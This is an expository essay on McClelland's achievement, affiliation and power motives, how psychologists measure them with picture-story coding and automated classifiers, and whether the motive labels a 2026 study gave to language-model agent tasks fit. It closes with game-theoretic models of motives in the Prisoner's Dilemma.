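# Affiliation, power and achievement as social motives in the behaviour of language-model agents

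## Achievement, affiliation and power: what they mean and how they are measured

A conversational AI system usually talks differently depending on its task. It tends to be warm when its user asks it to comfort a grieving friend, to press a claim when it has to win a refund from an airline, and to weigh evidence when it has to agree with a colleague on a ranking of five job candidates.

Psychologists use three motives to describe comparable differences between people. A motive here is a lasting readiness to find one class of outcomes rewarding. People high in affiliation enjoy friendly relations, those high in power enjoy having an effect on others, and those high in achievement enjoy doing something well. The scheme owes most to the American psychologist David McClelland, who began work on it in the late 1940s. In 2026 researchers used it to sort conversation tasks for AI systems, placing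 small talk and support under affiliation, negotiation under power, and joint problem solving under achievement. It is hard to say whether a motive explains how the system then behaves or only renames the task. The answer depends a good deal on what the three words mean and how psychologists measure them.

Language models are programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A language model becomes a language-model agent when someone gives it a goal and lets it pursue that goal by taking turns or actions in an interaction. Researchers often add a personality prompt, an instruction to act as a person high or low on some trait. The traits usually come from the Big Five, which *Social Media Unrest Prediction during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Johannßen and Biemann, 2020) lists as openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These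 traits describe a person's usual style, whereas motives concern what the person wants. Two equally extraverted people may go to the same party, one to see friends and the other to win over an investor.

### From Murray's needs to three motives

The terms come from Henry Murray, who in 1938 published a catalogue of human needs and abbreviated them in a style psychologists still use, such as "n Achievement" for the need for achievement. With Christiana Morgan, Murray had also devised the Thematic Apperception Test, in which people make up stories about ambiguous pictures and a psychologist looks for unconscious needs in the stories. Schultheiss and Brunstein (2010), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the subject, describe how McClelland came to use the test. He distrusted questionnaires, partly because as a young man he had noticed that the values people professed in church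 on Sunday had little to do with how they behaved the rest of the week. When he and a graduate student, John Atkinson, wanted to measure hunger without asking people how hungry they were, a colleague suggested Murray's test. Unlike people who had just eaten breakfast, those who had gone 16 hours without food wrote about getting food and going without it.

Later researchers used that experiment as a template. They arouse a motive in some people but not others, and use the themes that appear more often in the aroused group's stories as scoring rules. For power, David Winter compared the effects of charismatic speeches with those of dull travel reports. For intimacy, a motive closely related to affiliation, Dan McAdams compared stories collected at parties and initiations with stories from a classroom. The rest of the method depends on the assumption that a person who writes many such themes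 when the motive has not been aroused must be high in it all the time.

According to Schultheiss and Köllner's *Implicit motives* (2021), the core of the achievement motive is the satisfaction of mastering a challenging task on one's own terms. People with a strong achievement motive like work that is hard but feasible. They want feedback, mostly on how they compare with their own earlier results, and care little about how they compare with other people. If someone tells them exactly how to proceed, they tend to lose interest and stop trying. They do well running a business they fully control and rather badly in management, where the work consists of delegating and finding compromises. An agent that has to agree on a joint ranking with a partner is more like the manager than the entrepreneur, so achievement is a slightly awkward label for that task.

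Affiliation is the capacity to enjoy establishing, keeping and repairing good relations, together with a dislike of separation. People high in it do well at tasks that need cooperation and worse at competitive ones. They also concede more readily to people whose goodwill matters to them, according to *Implicit motives* (Schultheiss, 2008), an earlier version of the same handbook chapter. But people high in affiliation also keep their distance from those who disagree with them, and in one cross-cultural study they reacted to isolation with envy and aggression.

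The power motive is the easiest of the three to misread. It is usually defined as a capacity to enjoy having a physical, mental or emotional impact on others, and to dislike being on the receiving end. Schultheiss and Köllner allow that people with a strong power motive may aim for dominance, but impact also includes teaching a class or giving unrequested help. In an experiment that Schultheiss recounts, people were filmed arguing their view on animal experiments to another person. Judges who watched the tapes found speakers with a strong power motive no more assertive and no less friendly than the others, but more persuasive and competent. This was because of their gestures, raised eyebrows and fluent speech, not what they said. An agent in a text chat cannot use gestures, facial expressions or spoken delivery.

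Oxford, Tiedtke and colleagues (2017), in *Endocrine and aggressive responses to competition are moderated by contest outcome*, had 326 people compete in a rigged ten-round contest and choose how loud a blast of noise their opponents would hear after losing a round. The team expected people with a stronger power motive to choose louder blasts over the contest, but found no direct association. A researcher who measures an agent's "power" by how aggressively it acts is therefore measuring something narrower than the motive.

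### The Picture Story Exercise

The method has been called the Picture Story Exercise since 1989, because by then McClelland's followers had long stopped using most of Murray's pictures and procedures. A session uses four to eight pictures of people in social situations, such as a ship's captain talking to a passenger or two women working in a laboratory. In *Are implicit motives revealed in mere words?* (Schultheiss, 2013), the pictures appeared on a screen in random order for ten seconds each, and after each one the writer had four minutes to type an imaginative story. *Motivational Incongruence and Well-Being at the Workplace* instead allowed five minutes and gave writers reminders such as "Who are the people?" *Need for Affiliation as a Motivational Add-On for Leadership Behaviors* asked for the characters' thoughts and feelings, what had happened before and what would happen next, and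 set 30 words as the minimum for coding a story.

Trained coders then read the stories for motive imagery, the passages that count as showing one of the motives. They look at what the characters wish, feel, intend or do. Most coders now use a manual by Winter, which merges several older ones so that a coder can score all three motives in a single reading. The manual also works on other material, such as speeches and diaries.

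| Motive | What a coder marks |
|---|---|
| Power | Forceful action; controlling others; trying to persuade; help or advice nobody asked for; a wish to impress or a concern with fame; stirring up strong feelings in others without sharing them |
| Achievement | Praise for a performance ("excellent"); approval of someone's goals or results; winning or competing; distress at failure; a unique accomplishment |
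| Affiliation | Good feeling within a relationship; sadness at a break and a wish to mend it; companionable activity; nurturing support |

An invented story illustrates how coders mark the three motives. "Lena kept at the clerk until he agreed to reopen her claim. Her brother had waited outside, and they walked home together, glad to be on speaking terms again. That night she finished the best drawing she had ever made." A coder would mark the first sentence for power, because Lena persuades someone, the second for affiliation and the third for achievement. If her brother had come to the counter and given her advice she hadn't asked for, the coder would have marked power again, however kindly he meant it. This rule matters when coding conversations in which an agent consoles someone, because much of the comfort people offer is advice. The achievement rules also count winning against others,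 although people high in achievement motivation supposedly care little about such comparisons.

Coders must reach 85 per cent agreement with an expert on practice material before they score new stories. Scoring one person's stories takes 20 to 30 minutes, and two coders scoring a sample of 100 people spend more than 80 hours between them.

Because people who write more also produce more imagery, researchers correct the scores for length. Rösch, Stanton and Schultheiss (2013), in *Implicit motives predict affective responses to emotional expressions*, first took the square root of each score plus one to make the distribution less skewed. They then used regression to predict each score from the length of the stories, and kept the difference between the actual and predicted scores as a measure of how far a person was above or below others who wrote about as much. Their 84 students wrote an average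 of 919 words across eight pictures, with uncorrected averages of 4.74 power images, 5.64 affiliation images and 7.04 achievement images, or roughly one image in every 53 words.

The scores depend a great deal on the pictures, so they don't show that these students cared more for achievement than for power. In the German and American samples that Schultheiss analysed, differences between pictures accounted for 50 to 58 per cent of the variation in achievement imagery and 55 to 61 per cent for affiliation, but only 5 to 10 per cent for power. Psychologists therefore give everyone the same pictures and compare the people. If a study instead gives one agent several different tasks, we should expect the imagery to shift from task to task whatever the agent is like.

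Scores are moderately stable. Results from two sessions correlate at 0.71 after a day, 0.52 after a month and 0.37 after a year, where 1 means that everyone keeps the same rank and 0 means no relation. Rösch and colleagues give a correlation of 0.25 after ten years.

Consistency within a session is a bigger problem. If a motive is a general disposition, someone who writes a lot about power for one picture ought to do so for the next. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this consistency, was between 0.36 and 0.61 in the samples from the 2013 study, against 0.69 to 0.81 for the questionnaires the same people filled in. Schultheiss and Köllner set out two replies from defenders of the method. The first, from Atkinson and David Birch, is that a motive subsides once a person has expressed it, so a story full of power imagery should be followed by one with less. Tests of that idea have given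 mixed results. The second is that people have if–then patterns, so that one writer brings in power whenever a picture has a boss in it and another whenever it has a couple. Schultheiss and two colleagues found that such patterns were moderately stable over two weeks, even with the pictures in a new order each time, and another team found the same over 18 months. The second reply is better supported, and it makes the situations in which a motive appears part of what the score measures.

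### Implicit and explicit motives

People's picture-story scores bore almost no relation to what they said about themselves in questionnaires, which embarrassed the field for decades. Critics in the 1970s took this as evidence that the stories were a poor measure. Other researchers wrote questionnaires for an "achievement motive" and treated them as measuring the same thing as the stories. In 1989 McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger proposed separate names for what the two methods measure. An implicit motive is one that a researcher infers from the stories a person writes, and an explicit motive is one that the person states.

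Story and questionnaire measures of the same motive barely correlate. A meta-analysis by Köllner and Schultheiss found average correlations of 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation and 0.04 for power, with values closer to zero in newer publications. To check whether this was because questionnaires lack pictures and cover different things, Schultheiss and others wrote a questionnaire around the same pictures, with items that followed Winter's categories. Its scores correlated with those from ordinary questionnaires but still not with those from the stories.

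Johannßen and Biemann report the mismatch between implicit and explicit motives as a weakness in the reliability of implicit motives. Strictly, it concerns validity, which is whether the stories measure what researchers think they measure. The best answer is that the two kinds of motive predict different behaviour. In a 1955 experiment, the implicit achievement motive predicted how well people solved scrambled words, while the value they openly placed on achievement predicted how they judged other people. More recently, Birk Hagemeyer and colleagues filmed people talking with an experimenter. The implicit affiliation motive predicted nonverbal friendly behaviour, such as smiling, while the explicit motive predicted verbal friendly behaviour, such as telling the experimenter about oneself.

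The two kinds of motive also respond to different cues. Implicit motives respond mainly to things like faces and the feel of a task. When experimenters told people to pursue a power-related goal, the implicit power motive was related to their commitment and performance only if they had first pictured the goal in their minds. Strangers who watch a conversation also seem to perceive the speakers' explicit motives. In *Motive Perception at First Impressions*, observers' ratings of all three motives after a short filmed conversation agreed with the speakers' self-reports.

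The implicit motive is an odd model for a language-model agent because the agent receives its goal in words and acts in words, and in people both of these belong to explicit motives. An instruction such as "you value close relationships" is much more like a questionnaire answer than a disposition that shows only in stories. Anyone who applies McClelland's labels to agents has to decide whether they mean implicit or explicit motives, and the picture-story evidence supports only the implicit ones.

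### From word counts to trained classifiers

Because hand coding takes so long, psychologists have been trying to automate it since the 1960s. The early programs counted words from special dictionaries. Scores from Charles Smith's dictionaries matched those of expert coders fairly well for achievement and affiliation, but less well for power. Smith warned that a word list tuned to stories about one set of pictures could fail on other texts.

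For the 2013 study, Schultheiss used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a general program that calculates what percentage of a text's words falls into each of several dozen categories, such as anger, friends or tentative language. Psychologists have used it widely, and researchers now run it on agents' conversations too. Schultheiss wanted to know whether certain marker words could replace a coder's judgement. "Accomplished" seems a safe sign of achievement, but "missing" is a poor sign of affiliation because people can miss a bus as well as a wife.

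He looked for categories that went with the human scores in both his German and his American sample. Achievement imagery went with achievement words and optimism, and with fewer negations and fewer words about family. Affiliation imagery went with words for friends, social life and positive feelings. For power only two categories held up, and they gave this formula:

estimated power = 0.408 + 0.815 × ln(1 + anger) − 0.883 × ln(1 + tentative)

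Here "anger" and "tentative" are percentages of all words, and the result is in standard deviations from the average writer. Such estimates correlated with human coding at 0.35 to 0.42 for power, 0.45 to 0.52 for achievement and about 0.5 for affiliation. They also rose when experimenters aroused the motives, which is a point in their favour.

The formula misses much of what a human coder would notice, though. It treats angry words as a sign of the power motive, which the motive's definition warns against. Tentative words lower the estimates for all three motives, which is one reason the estimates overlap far more than human scores do. A writer who went from the American students' average of about 1.6 per cent tentative words to none would gain roughly 0.8 of a standard deviation in estimated power, even if the text said nothing more about influencing people. Language models differ in how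 much they hedge, and the same model may hedge less when bargaining than when comforting someone. Under this formula, either difference would look like a difference in motive.

Trained classifiers do much better. These are language models trained on sentences that people have already scored, and they estimate the probability that a new sentence contains, say, affiliation imagery. Nilsson, Runge and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'*, trained theirs on 85,028 sentences. In scores for whole persons, based on stories not used in training, the classifiers' agreement with human coders was 0.85 for achievement, 0.87 for power and 0.89 for affiliation, where 1 is perfect. The *Supplemental Material for Automatic Implicit Motives Codings are at Least as Accurate* reports typical agreement between two human coders of 0.81, 0.75 and 0.82 for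 the same motives, in the same order. The classifiers also reproduced the results of two classic arousal experiments. When new coders scored the sentences on which the classifier and the original coder disagreed most, they agreed with the classifier in 85 per cent of cases.

The supplement reports that agreement drops to 0.70 for achievement, 0.65 for power and 0.74 for affiliation when single sentences are scored. The higher figures come from adding up many sentences per person, and a short conversation has few. Accuracy also depends on the picture. An earlier version of the achievement classifier agreed with coders at 0.86 on stories about a scene of applause, but at only 0.19 on stories about a couple by a river. Presumably few people write about achievement in response to the second picture. If so, the classifier is least accurate in situations that don't prompt the motive, and a researcher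 would have to study those situations to find a motive that the task had not introduced.

Other teams have built their own classifiers. *Automatically Coding Implicit Motives in Picture Story Exercises* (Brede and colleagues, 2025) presents one that handles several languages with accuracy comparable to experts'. *Motivational Computing* (Ring, 2026) announced another, trained on more than 350,000 sentences, which still makes mistakes with idiom, metaphor and implied meaning. *Comparing automated Implicit Motive models* (Ring, 2026) tested all three teams' classifiers on the 1,358 practice sentences from Winter's manual. Ring's own classifier correlated with the expert scores at 0.77 to 0.86, compared with 0.60 to 0.71 for Nilsson's and 0.59 to 0.64 for Brede's. The three disagreed, for example, on a sentence in which two people laugh about the time one of them pushed the other through the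 ice while skating. The manual scores it for both power and affiliation. Ring's classifier found both motives, Brede's found only power, and Nilsson's found neither.

### Scores on text that a model wrote

A researcher could use these tools to measure how much of an agent's messages concerns influence, closeness or excellence. If every model were given the same prompts, the results could show that one writes more about friendship than another. Ring advises scoring part of any new kind of text by hand first, because the existing classifiers agree less well with human coders on political speeches than on picture stories. Dialogue probably differs from picture stories even more than speeches do. Picture stories are about other people, and in the American sample words such as "I" and "we" made up about 0.35 per cent of the text. An agent in a negotiation, by contrast, talks about itself and the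 person opposite in nearly every line.

Even an accurate score can mislead about the need behind it. Soni, Nilsson and colleagues (2025), in *Who We Are, Where We Are*, applied the Nilsson classifiers to social-media posts and found that affiliation language was associated with lower well-being when other features were taken into account. They suggest that people who write a great deal about closeness may have too little of it. When the writer is a person, a researcher can check this by asking about their friendships or watching how they behave in company.

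Inferring a motive from imagery is harder to justify for a model than for a person. In people, the inference rests on decades of experiments in which arousing a motive changed the stories they wrote, and on links between the stories and behaviour outside the test, such as solving scrambled words or smiling at a stranger. A language model has learned to write refund claims and condolences from human examples, and it can produce either on request. Under Winter's rules an attempt to persuade counts as power, so any competent request for a refund will score for power, whether a person or a model wrote it. Some researchers have given models the picture-story test itself, but that does not remove the difficulty.

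## How tasks are sorted by the motive they call on

McClelland's three words describe people, but they can also be applied to conversation tasks. Calling a refund dispute a power task means that it offers something a person high in the power motive would enjoy, such as the chance to change a seller's mind. Psychologists call a feature of a situation that can satisfy a motive an incentive. Here, "task goal" means the motive that a researcher says a task mainly calls on. The task goal stays the same whoever carries out the task.

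*Navigating Motivation* (Chierchia, Przyrembel and colleagues, 2021) explains that psychologists usually think of motives both as lasting dispositions and as states that depend on the context. Somebody with a weak power motive can still want to win an argument once it has started. A task goal is therefore a prediction about the state the task will bring on in most people.

### Motive, expectancy and incentive

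In the theory behind the labels, behaviour depends on the strength of the motive, on how likely the person thinks success is (the expectancy), and on the value of the incentive. John Atkinson, who had run the hunger experiment with McClelland, put the three together in a formula for achievement in 1957:

tendency to take on a task = motive × probability of success × incentive

incentive = 1 − probability of success

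Because the terms multiply, the tendency is zero if any term is zero, so even a person who cares a great deal about doing well won't attempt a hopeless task. The second line expresses the idea that people take more pride in succeeding at something hard. The table shows the formula's results for two people, with motive strengths of 1 and 4.

| Probability of success | Incentive | Tendency, motive of 1 | Tendency, motive of 4 |
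|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

The tendency peaks at a probability of 0.5, which fits the finding that people high in achievement motivation prefer tasks of medium difficulty. The gap between the two people is also largest there, at 0.75, compared with 0.27 for the very hard and very easy tasks. Tasks of medium difficulty are therefore best for detecting the achievement motive, because people with strong and weak motives behave more alike on the others.

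Atkinson also allowed for fear of failure. He gave it the same form with a minus sign, so the strength of the fear is subtracted from the strength of the motive before the multiplication. Someone with a motive of 1 and a fear of 3 scores −0.5 at medium difficulty and only −0.18 at either extreme, and so has most reason to avoid the tasks that attract an achiever. Schultheiss's 2008 chapter reports that people low in achievement motivation do typically avoid medium-difficulty tasks, but attributes this more simply to the effort such tasks take and to success being neither quick nor certain.

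Under the formula, how strongly a task calls on achievement depends on how hard it is for whoever does it, which makes tasks hard to label. In the 2026 experiment, agents agreed on a ranking in 30 to 90 per cent of conversations, depending on their personality prompt. If those rates stand in for the probability of success, probability times incentive is 0.21 for the agents that agreed least often and 0.09 for those that agreed most often. The same task would then call on achievement more than twice as strongly in some agents as in others.

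The rule that incentive equals one minus the probability of success also makes sense only for achievement. A friend's goodwill doesn't lose its value because it was easy to win. For affiliation and power, a researcher can still multiply motive, expectancy and incentive, but has to find the value of the incentive another way.

### The 2026 classification

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, gave agents Big Five personality prompts and had each agent hold four kinds of conversation with a neutral partner. They assigned every conversation a dominant social goal, a typical emotion and a level of cooperation.

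| Task | What the agent has to do | Dominant social goal | Emotion | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | Answer three casual questions, such as what it likes to do in its free time | Affiliation: rapport and self-disclosure | Joy | Medium to high |
| Refund dispute | As a buyer, get money back from a seller who wants a bad review removed | Power: assertion and influence | Anger | Low to medium |
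| Ranking task | Agree with a partner on the order in which to save five artworks from a museum fire | Achievement: joint problem solving and coordination | Neutral | High |
| Empathetic dialogue | Comfort a partner who has, for instance, failed an exam again | Affiliation: emotional support and care | Sadness | Very high |

The team cites McClelland's textbook *Human Motivation* for the social goals but did not measure them, either by asking independent raters to sort the tasks or by scoring the agents' messages for motive imagery. They did measure emotion, using a language model as the judge, and one label did not match the results. The empathetic dialogues are labelled sad, but the model rated them positive and calm, presumably because the partner was sad and the agent was soothing. A label can describe the situation correctly and still be wrong about how the agent behaves in it, and the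 same could be true of the social goals.

The argument partly depends on these labels, because Han and colleagues conclude that the agents' language and behaviour varied with the social goal of each task. But the refund dispute is the only power task, and it is also the only one involving anger and the least cooperative. If agents behave differently in it, the reason could be the power motive, the anger or the lack of cooperation.

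Affiliation is the only goal with two tasks, small talk and empathetic dialogue, so it offers the only internal check on the scheme. If the goal is what matters, these two tasks should resemble each other more than either resembles the others. They didn't on one important measure. A language-model judge could tell high from low personality prompts most easily in small talk and the ranking task, and less easily in the refund dispute and the empathetic dialogue.

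### Whether the labels fit what people do

The description of power as "assertion and influence" combines two things that did not go together in the filmed arguments about animal experiments. In *Inhibited Power Motivation and Persuasive Communication*, Schultheiss and Brunstein (2002) had 68 people argue their view to a man who listened without reacting, and four observers rated the tapes. The power motive had an effect of 0.04 on how assertive a speaker seemed and −0.01 on how sociable, where 0 means no relation.

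Taken alone, the power motive made no difference to persuasiveness either (−0.03), though summaries of the experiment usually say that speakers high in power were more persuasive. The motive helped only people who scored high in inhibition, measured by how often the word "not" appears in their stories, and who had just spent several minutes imagining how they would win the discussion. Speakers with a strong power motive who met both conditions were the most persuasive of all. Among people low in inhibition who had done the same exercise, those with a strong power motive came across as less persuasive than those with a weak one. Without the exercise, neither motive nor inhibition mattered much.

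So an agent that presses its claim harder in a refund dispute is not doing what people high in the power motive did in this experiment. But the experiment involved a speech to a silent listener, with no money at stake. Evidence from bargaining, which is closer to a refund dispute, supports the label better. *The Motivational Basis of Concessions and Compromise*, by Langner and Winter, cites several earlier studies that link the power motive to an exploitative and aggressive style of negotiating. Power is a defensible label for the refund dispute, as long as nobody treats assertiveness as a measure of the motive in general.

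In the ranking task the two agents begin with exactly opposite orders, so at least one has to give way. Achievement fits this task badly because, as in management, it makes compromise difficult. Winter found signs of this difficulty among American presidents. Those whose inaugural speeches contained a lot of achievement imagery, such as Wilson, Hoover, Nixon and Carter, tended to start with idealistic goals and, in historians' judgement, to be very active but produce few results. Winter's explanation is that they couldn't keep control of their plans, grew frustrated and clung to their goals instead of bargaining.

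The ranking task also lacks a standard of excellence. Han and colleagues recorded whether the agents agreed and how far each moved from its first ranking, but not whether the final ranking was any good. The achievement motive is centrally about doing something well, and agreeing is the only thing the agents can do well here. The achievement label would suit a version in which experts had fixed the best order beforehand and the agents learned after each round how close they were to it. The current task fits affiliation at least as well, since people high in affiliation do well at work that needs cooperation.

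The most direct human evidence on affiliation itself concerns diplomatic concessions. Langner and Winter collected 67 documents from four international crises, two that ended peacefully (Munich in 1938 and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962) and two that ended in fighting (Poland in 1939 and the Bay of Pigs in 1961). Coders marked each sentence that offered or accepted a concession, for example by proposing mediation or promising to withdraw weapons, and each sentence that rejected a concession or threatened escalation. Another coder had already scored the same documents for motive imagery with Winter's manual.

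When the analysis took both motives into account, concessions rose with affiliation imagery (a standardised coefficient of 0.50) and fell with power imagery (−0.52). When each motive was analysed separately, the relations were much weaker (0.19 and −0.22), and with 67 documents they could be due to chance. The difference arises because the two kinds of imagery tended to appear in the same documents, with a correlation of roughly 0.6 implied by the published figures. The link between affiliation and concessions therefore shows clearly only when power imagery is held constant. Together the two motives account for about a fifth of the variation in concessions.

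The coders may have counted the same thing twice, since a threat of military action is both power imagery and a refusal to concede. Langner and Winter answer that the two often occur separately. Khrushchev, for example, made a large concession in sentences with no motive imagery when he offered to remove the weapons that Kennedy regarded as offensive if the United States removed its own from Turkey. Their answer is reasonable but doesn't rule out some overlap.

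The same pair also ran an experiment in which 118 students played an adviser to Kennedy and drafted a reply to a letter from Khrushchev. Some received a version without the affiliation sentences, and others a version without the power sentences. Half the letters in each group contained an explicit offer. The students' replies showed the same relations between motives and concessions as the diplomatic documents. Their replies also depended on the imagery in the letter they received and on whether it contained an offer. This second result matters for agents because the partner's last message is a large part of the situation in a conversation. For example, when a seller writes angrily, the buyer reads power imagery before writing a reply.

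People high in affiliation do not always give way. Langner and Winter describe them as cooperative when they feel safe but defensive, even hostile, under threat. In the 23 documents from the two crises that ended in fighting, affiliation imagery had little relation to concessions (0.13). This fits their description, although the sample is small. A hostile seller might therefore make an affiliative buyer more stubborn.

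Empathetic dialogue could be sorted under affiliation or care. Under the coding rules in Winter's manual, it is affiliation, because that category includes nurturing support. Many other psychologists separate affiliation, the need to be liked or to belong, from care, the wish to look after someone else. Chierchia and colleagues had people sort words among seven motives and used the results to map how the motives relate. Care and affiliation lay close together, but affiliation was nearer to fear. Power, achievement and consumption (the wish to acquire things) were on the opposite side, with power nearest to anger. Most of this pattern appeared again when other people rated how well the words described their current feelings. On this map, small talk would be affiliation and comforting someone would be care. The refund dispute could go under power or anger, or under consumption, because the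 buyer also wants the money back.

### A dominant goal among several

Han and colleagues can fairly reply to most of these objections that their labels name a task's dominant social goal, which doesn't exclude others. The human evidence supports them. In *Goal Imagery*, Schultheiss and Brunstein gave people a social goal with incentives for both power and affiliation. Once people had pictured themselves pursuing it, the strength of each motive predicted how committed they felt. The shortened Khrushchev letter, before anyone removed sentences from it, contained 14 sentences with power imagery and 9 with affiliation imagery. Power was dominant, but calling it simply a power letter would overlook more than a third of those 23 sentences.

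However, the dominant incentive in a task may not be the one that drives a particular agent. Suppose that in a refund dispute, probability times incentive is 0.4 for power and 0.1 for affiliation (the numbers are invented), so power dominates the task. A buyer with a power motive of 1 and an affiliation motive of 5 would still have a stronger tendency towards friendliness (0.5) than towards influence (0.4). To predict what the buyer will do, we need to know the buyer's motives as well as the task.

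Psychologists can check which motive a task calls on by measuring people's motive scores and their behaviour in the task. If a conversation calls on power, people with high and low power scores should behave differently in it, and the difference should be larger than in small talk. Nobody has run that test on agents with these four tasks. Han and colleagues varied the agents' Big Five traits but not their motives.

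Without such a test, researchers can easily argue in a circle. Langner and Winter cite the psychologist Janusz Grzelak's warning that researchers often judge whether a negotiator is cooperative or competitive by the outcome, then use that judgment to explain the outcome. The same can happen with task goals. A researcher calls a negotiation a power task because people assert themselves in negotiations, sees an agent assert itself, and concludes that the power goal was responsible. If the agent is friendly instead, the researcher can attribute that to a secondary goal.

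Tasks also differ in how much they let personality affect behaviour. The political scientist Fred Greenstein suggested that individual personality matters most in situations that are new or unstructured, stir up emotion and leave expectations unclear. A refund dispute may be heated, but if an agent's instructions already fix its role, goal and opening demand, we expect those instructions to account for most of what it does.

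### Other ways to sort the same tasks

Earlier tests of agents' social skills sorted conversations by categories other than McClelland's motives. Their results for models from 2023 and 2024 are out of date, but their categories show what depends on how conversations are sorted.

*AgentSense* (Mou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) took 1,225 scenarios from film and television scripts and grouped the characters' goals by Clayton Alderfer's 1969 theory, which reduced Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs to existence, relatedness and growth. Existence included obtaining and providing information. Relatedness covered building and maintaining relationships and identifying with a group, and growth covered cooperation, competition and conflict resolution. Small talk and empathetic dialogue would both fall under relatedness, as they both fall under affiliation, although an agent that answers three questions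 about itself is also providing information, which belongs under existence. The refund dispute and the ranking task would both fall under growth, so this scheme would not separate power from achievement.

The growth class was also a poor guide to how agents performed. Mou and colleagues found that the models of the time did well at cooperation and worst at competition and conflict resolution, though all three belong to that class. Predicting success required knowing whether the characters' aims conflicted.

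Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) described the 90 scenarios in *SOTOPIA* in a similar way. They aimed for a range of cooperative, competitive and mixed goals, and gave each agent a private goal that its partner could not see. In one scenario, the buyer of an antique chair wants to pay $80 and the seller wants $90. "Cooperative" and "competitive" describe how two goals relate, whereas "power" describes what one party wants. *SOTOPIA* does include achievement and power, but as characters' personal values. The team could therefore give a scenario about comforting a friend to a character who values power, which separates the character's values from the task in a way that the 2026 labels don't.

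Zhou and colleagues also scored conversations without choosing a single dominant goal. A judge rated each agent on seven scales, including goal completion, the effect on the relationship, and financial or material benefit. The separate scores would show that a buyer who got a full refund by insulting the seller gained money but harmed the relationship.

The interpersonal circumplex is older than either system and describes behaviour instead of goals. It places any social act on two independent axes, one from cold to warm and the other from submissive to dominant. Kind but firm advice is warm and dominant, a threat is cold and dominant, and a grudging apology is cold and submissive. People tend to respond to warmth with warmth and to dominance with submission. Han and colleagues draw on this tradition when they note that people adjust both their agreeableness and their dominance to their partner's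 style.

The persuasion experiment is evidence against equating affiliation with the warm end of the map and power with the dominant end, since the power motive there had no relation to how assertive people seemed. It also suggests that assertiveness and friendliness are not opposites, because observers found the more assertive speakers more sociable too, with a correlation of 0.60. However, the assertiveness score included ratings of how extraverted the speaker seemed, and extraversion is partly a matter of warmth. Achievement has no place on the map, because a wish to do something well need not involve anyone else.

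The last three columns below apply each scheme's definitions to the four tasks of 2026. Neither Mou's team nor Zhou's worked with these tasks, and Han and colleagues did not place them on the circumplex.

| Task | Han and colleagues | Mou and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Interpersonal circumplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | Affiliation | Relatedness, or existence if the exchange of information counts most | Cooperative | Warm, neither dominant nor submissive |
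| Refund dispute | Power | Growth (competition or conflict resolution) | Mixed, since money and the review can be traded | Dominant, probably cold |
| Ranking task | Achievement | Growth (cooperation) | Mixed, since both want agreement but start from opposite orders | Fairly warm, dominance open |
| Empathetic dialogue | Affiliation | Relatedness (emotional support) | Cooperative | Very warm |

All four schemes can group small talk with comfort. They differ over the refund dispute and the ranking task, which only McClelland's motives and the circumplex clearly separate. If agents concede more over artworks than over refunds, Han and colleagues can say that one task calls on achievement and the other on power. Under Zhou and colleagues' categories, a simpler explanation is that the agents' interests conflict less over the artworks. A buyer who accepts half a refund loses half the money, but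 an agent gives up nothing of its own by moving a painting down a list.

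## Motives as changes in how an agent values payoffs

How much a buyer loses by accepting half a refund depends on what the buyer values as well as on the price. A buyer who mainly wants to stay on good terms with the seller may consider half the money a good result. Before language models could negotiate, computer scientists used this idea to give artificial agents the three motives. They modelled each motive as a formula that converts a game's payoffs into the value an agent places on them. These models therefore separate the task's payoffs from the agent's motive, which a label such as "power task" combines.

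### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known game for this purpose is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can stay silent (cooperate) or inform on the other (defect). A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation payoff, T. Two cooperators each get the reward, R, and two defectors each get the punishment, P. A player who cooperates with a defector gets the sucker's payoff, S. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T > R > P > S, for example with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

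With these numbers, defecting always earns one point more than cooperating, with 4 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 2 instead of 1 if the partner defects. Two players who choose on this basis both defect and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

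### A preferred size of payoff

Merrick and Shafi (2013), in *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation*, gave each agent a preferred size of payoff, written I*. In the game above, the agent values an outcome that pays I as follows:

perceived payoff = 4 − |I − I*|

The agent values a payoff of exactly I* at 4, the highest payoff in the game, and values any other payoff one point less for each point it differs from I*. A payoff above I* is therefore worth less to the agent than I* itself.

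High values of I* represent the power motive, moderate values achievement and low values affiliation. This mapping is based on research into the goals people choose. People with a strong power motive choose large incentives whatever the odds, and people with a strong achievement motive choose moderate ones, as Atkinson's formula predicts. People with a strong affiliation motive may choose small, safe incentives, which Merrick and Shafi interpret as a way of avoiding public competition and conflict.

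| Outcome for the agent | Actual payoff | Power (I* = 3.8) | Achievement (I* = 3.3) | Affiliation (I* = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, partner cooperates | 4 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Cooperates, partner defects | 1 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.8 |

The power agent ranks the outcomes in the same order as in the original game. Defecting is still better against a cooperator (3.8 versus 3.2) and against a defector (2.2 versus 1.2), so two power agents both defect.

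For the achievement agent, the best reply to cooperation is cooperation (3.7 against 3.3), and the best reply to defection is defection (2.7 against 1.7). Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria for a pair of achievement agents, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 3.7p + 1.7(1 − p) and defecting is worth 3.3p + 2.7(1 − p). An achievement agent therefore does better by cooperating only when its partner is more than about 71% likely to cooperate.

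The affiliation agent prefers to cooperate whether the other player cooperates (2.2 to 1.2) or defects (3.8 to 3.2), so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium for two such agents.

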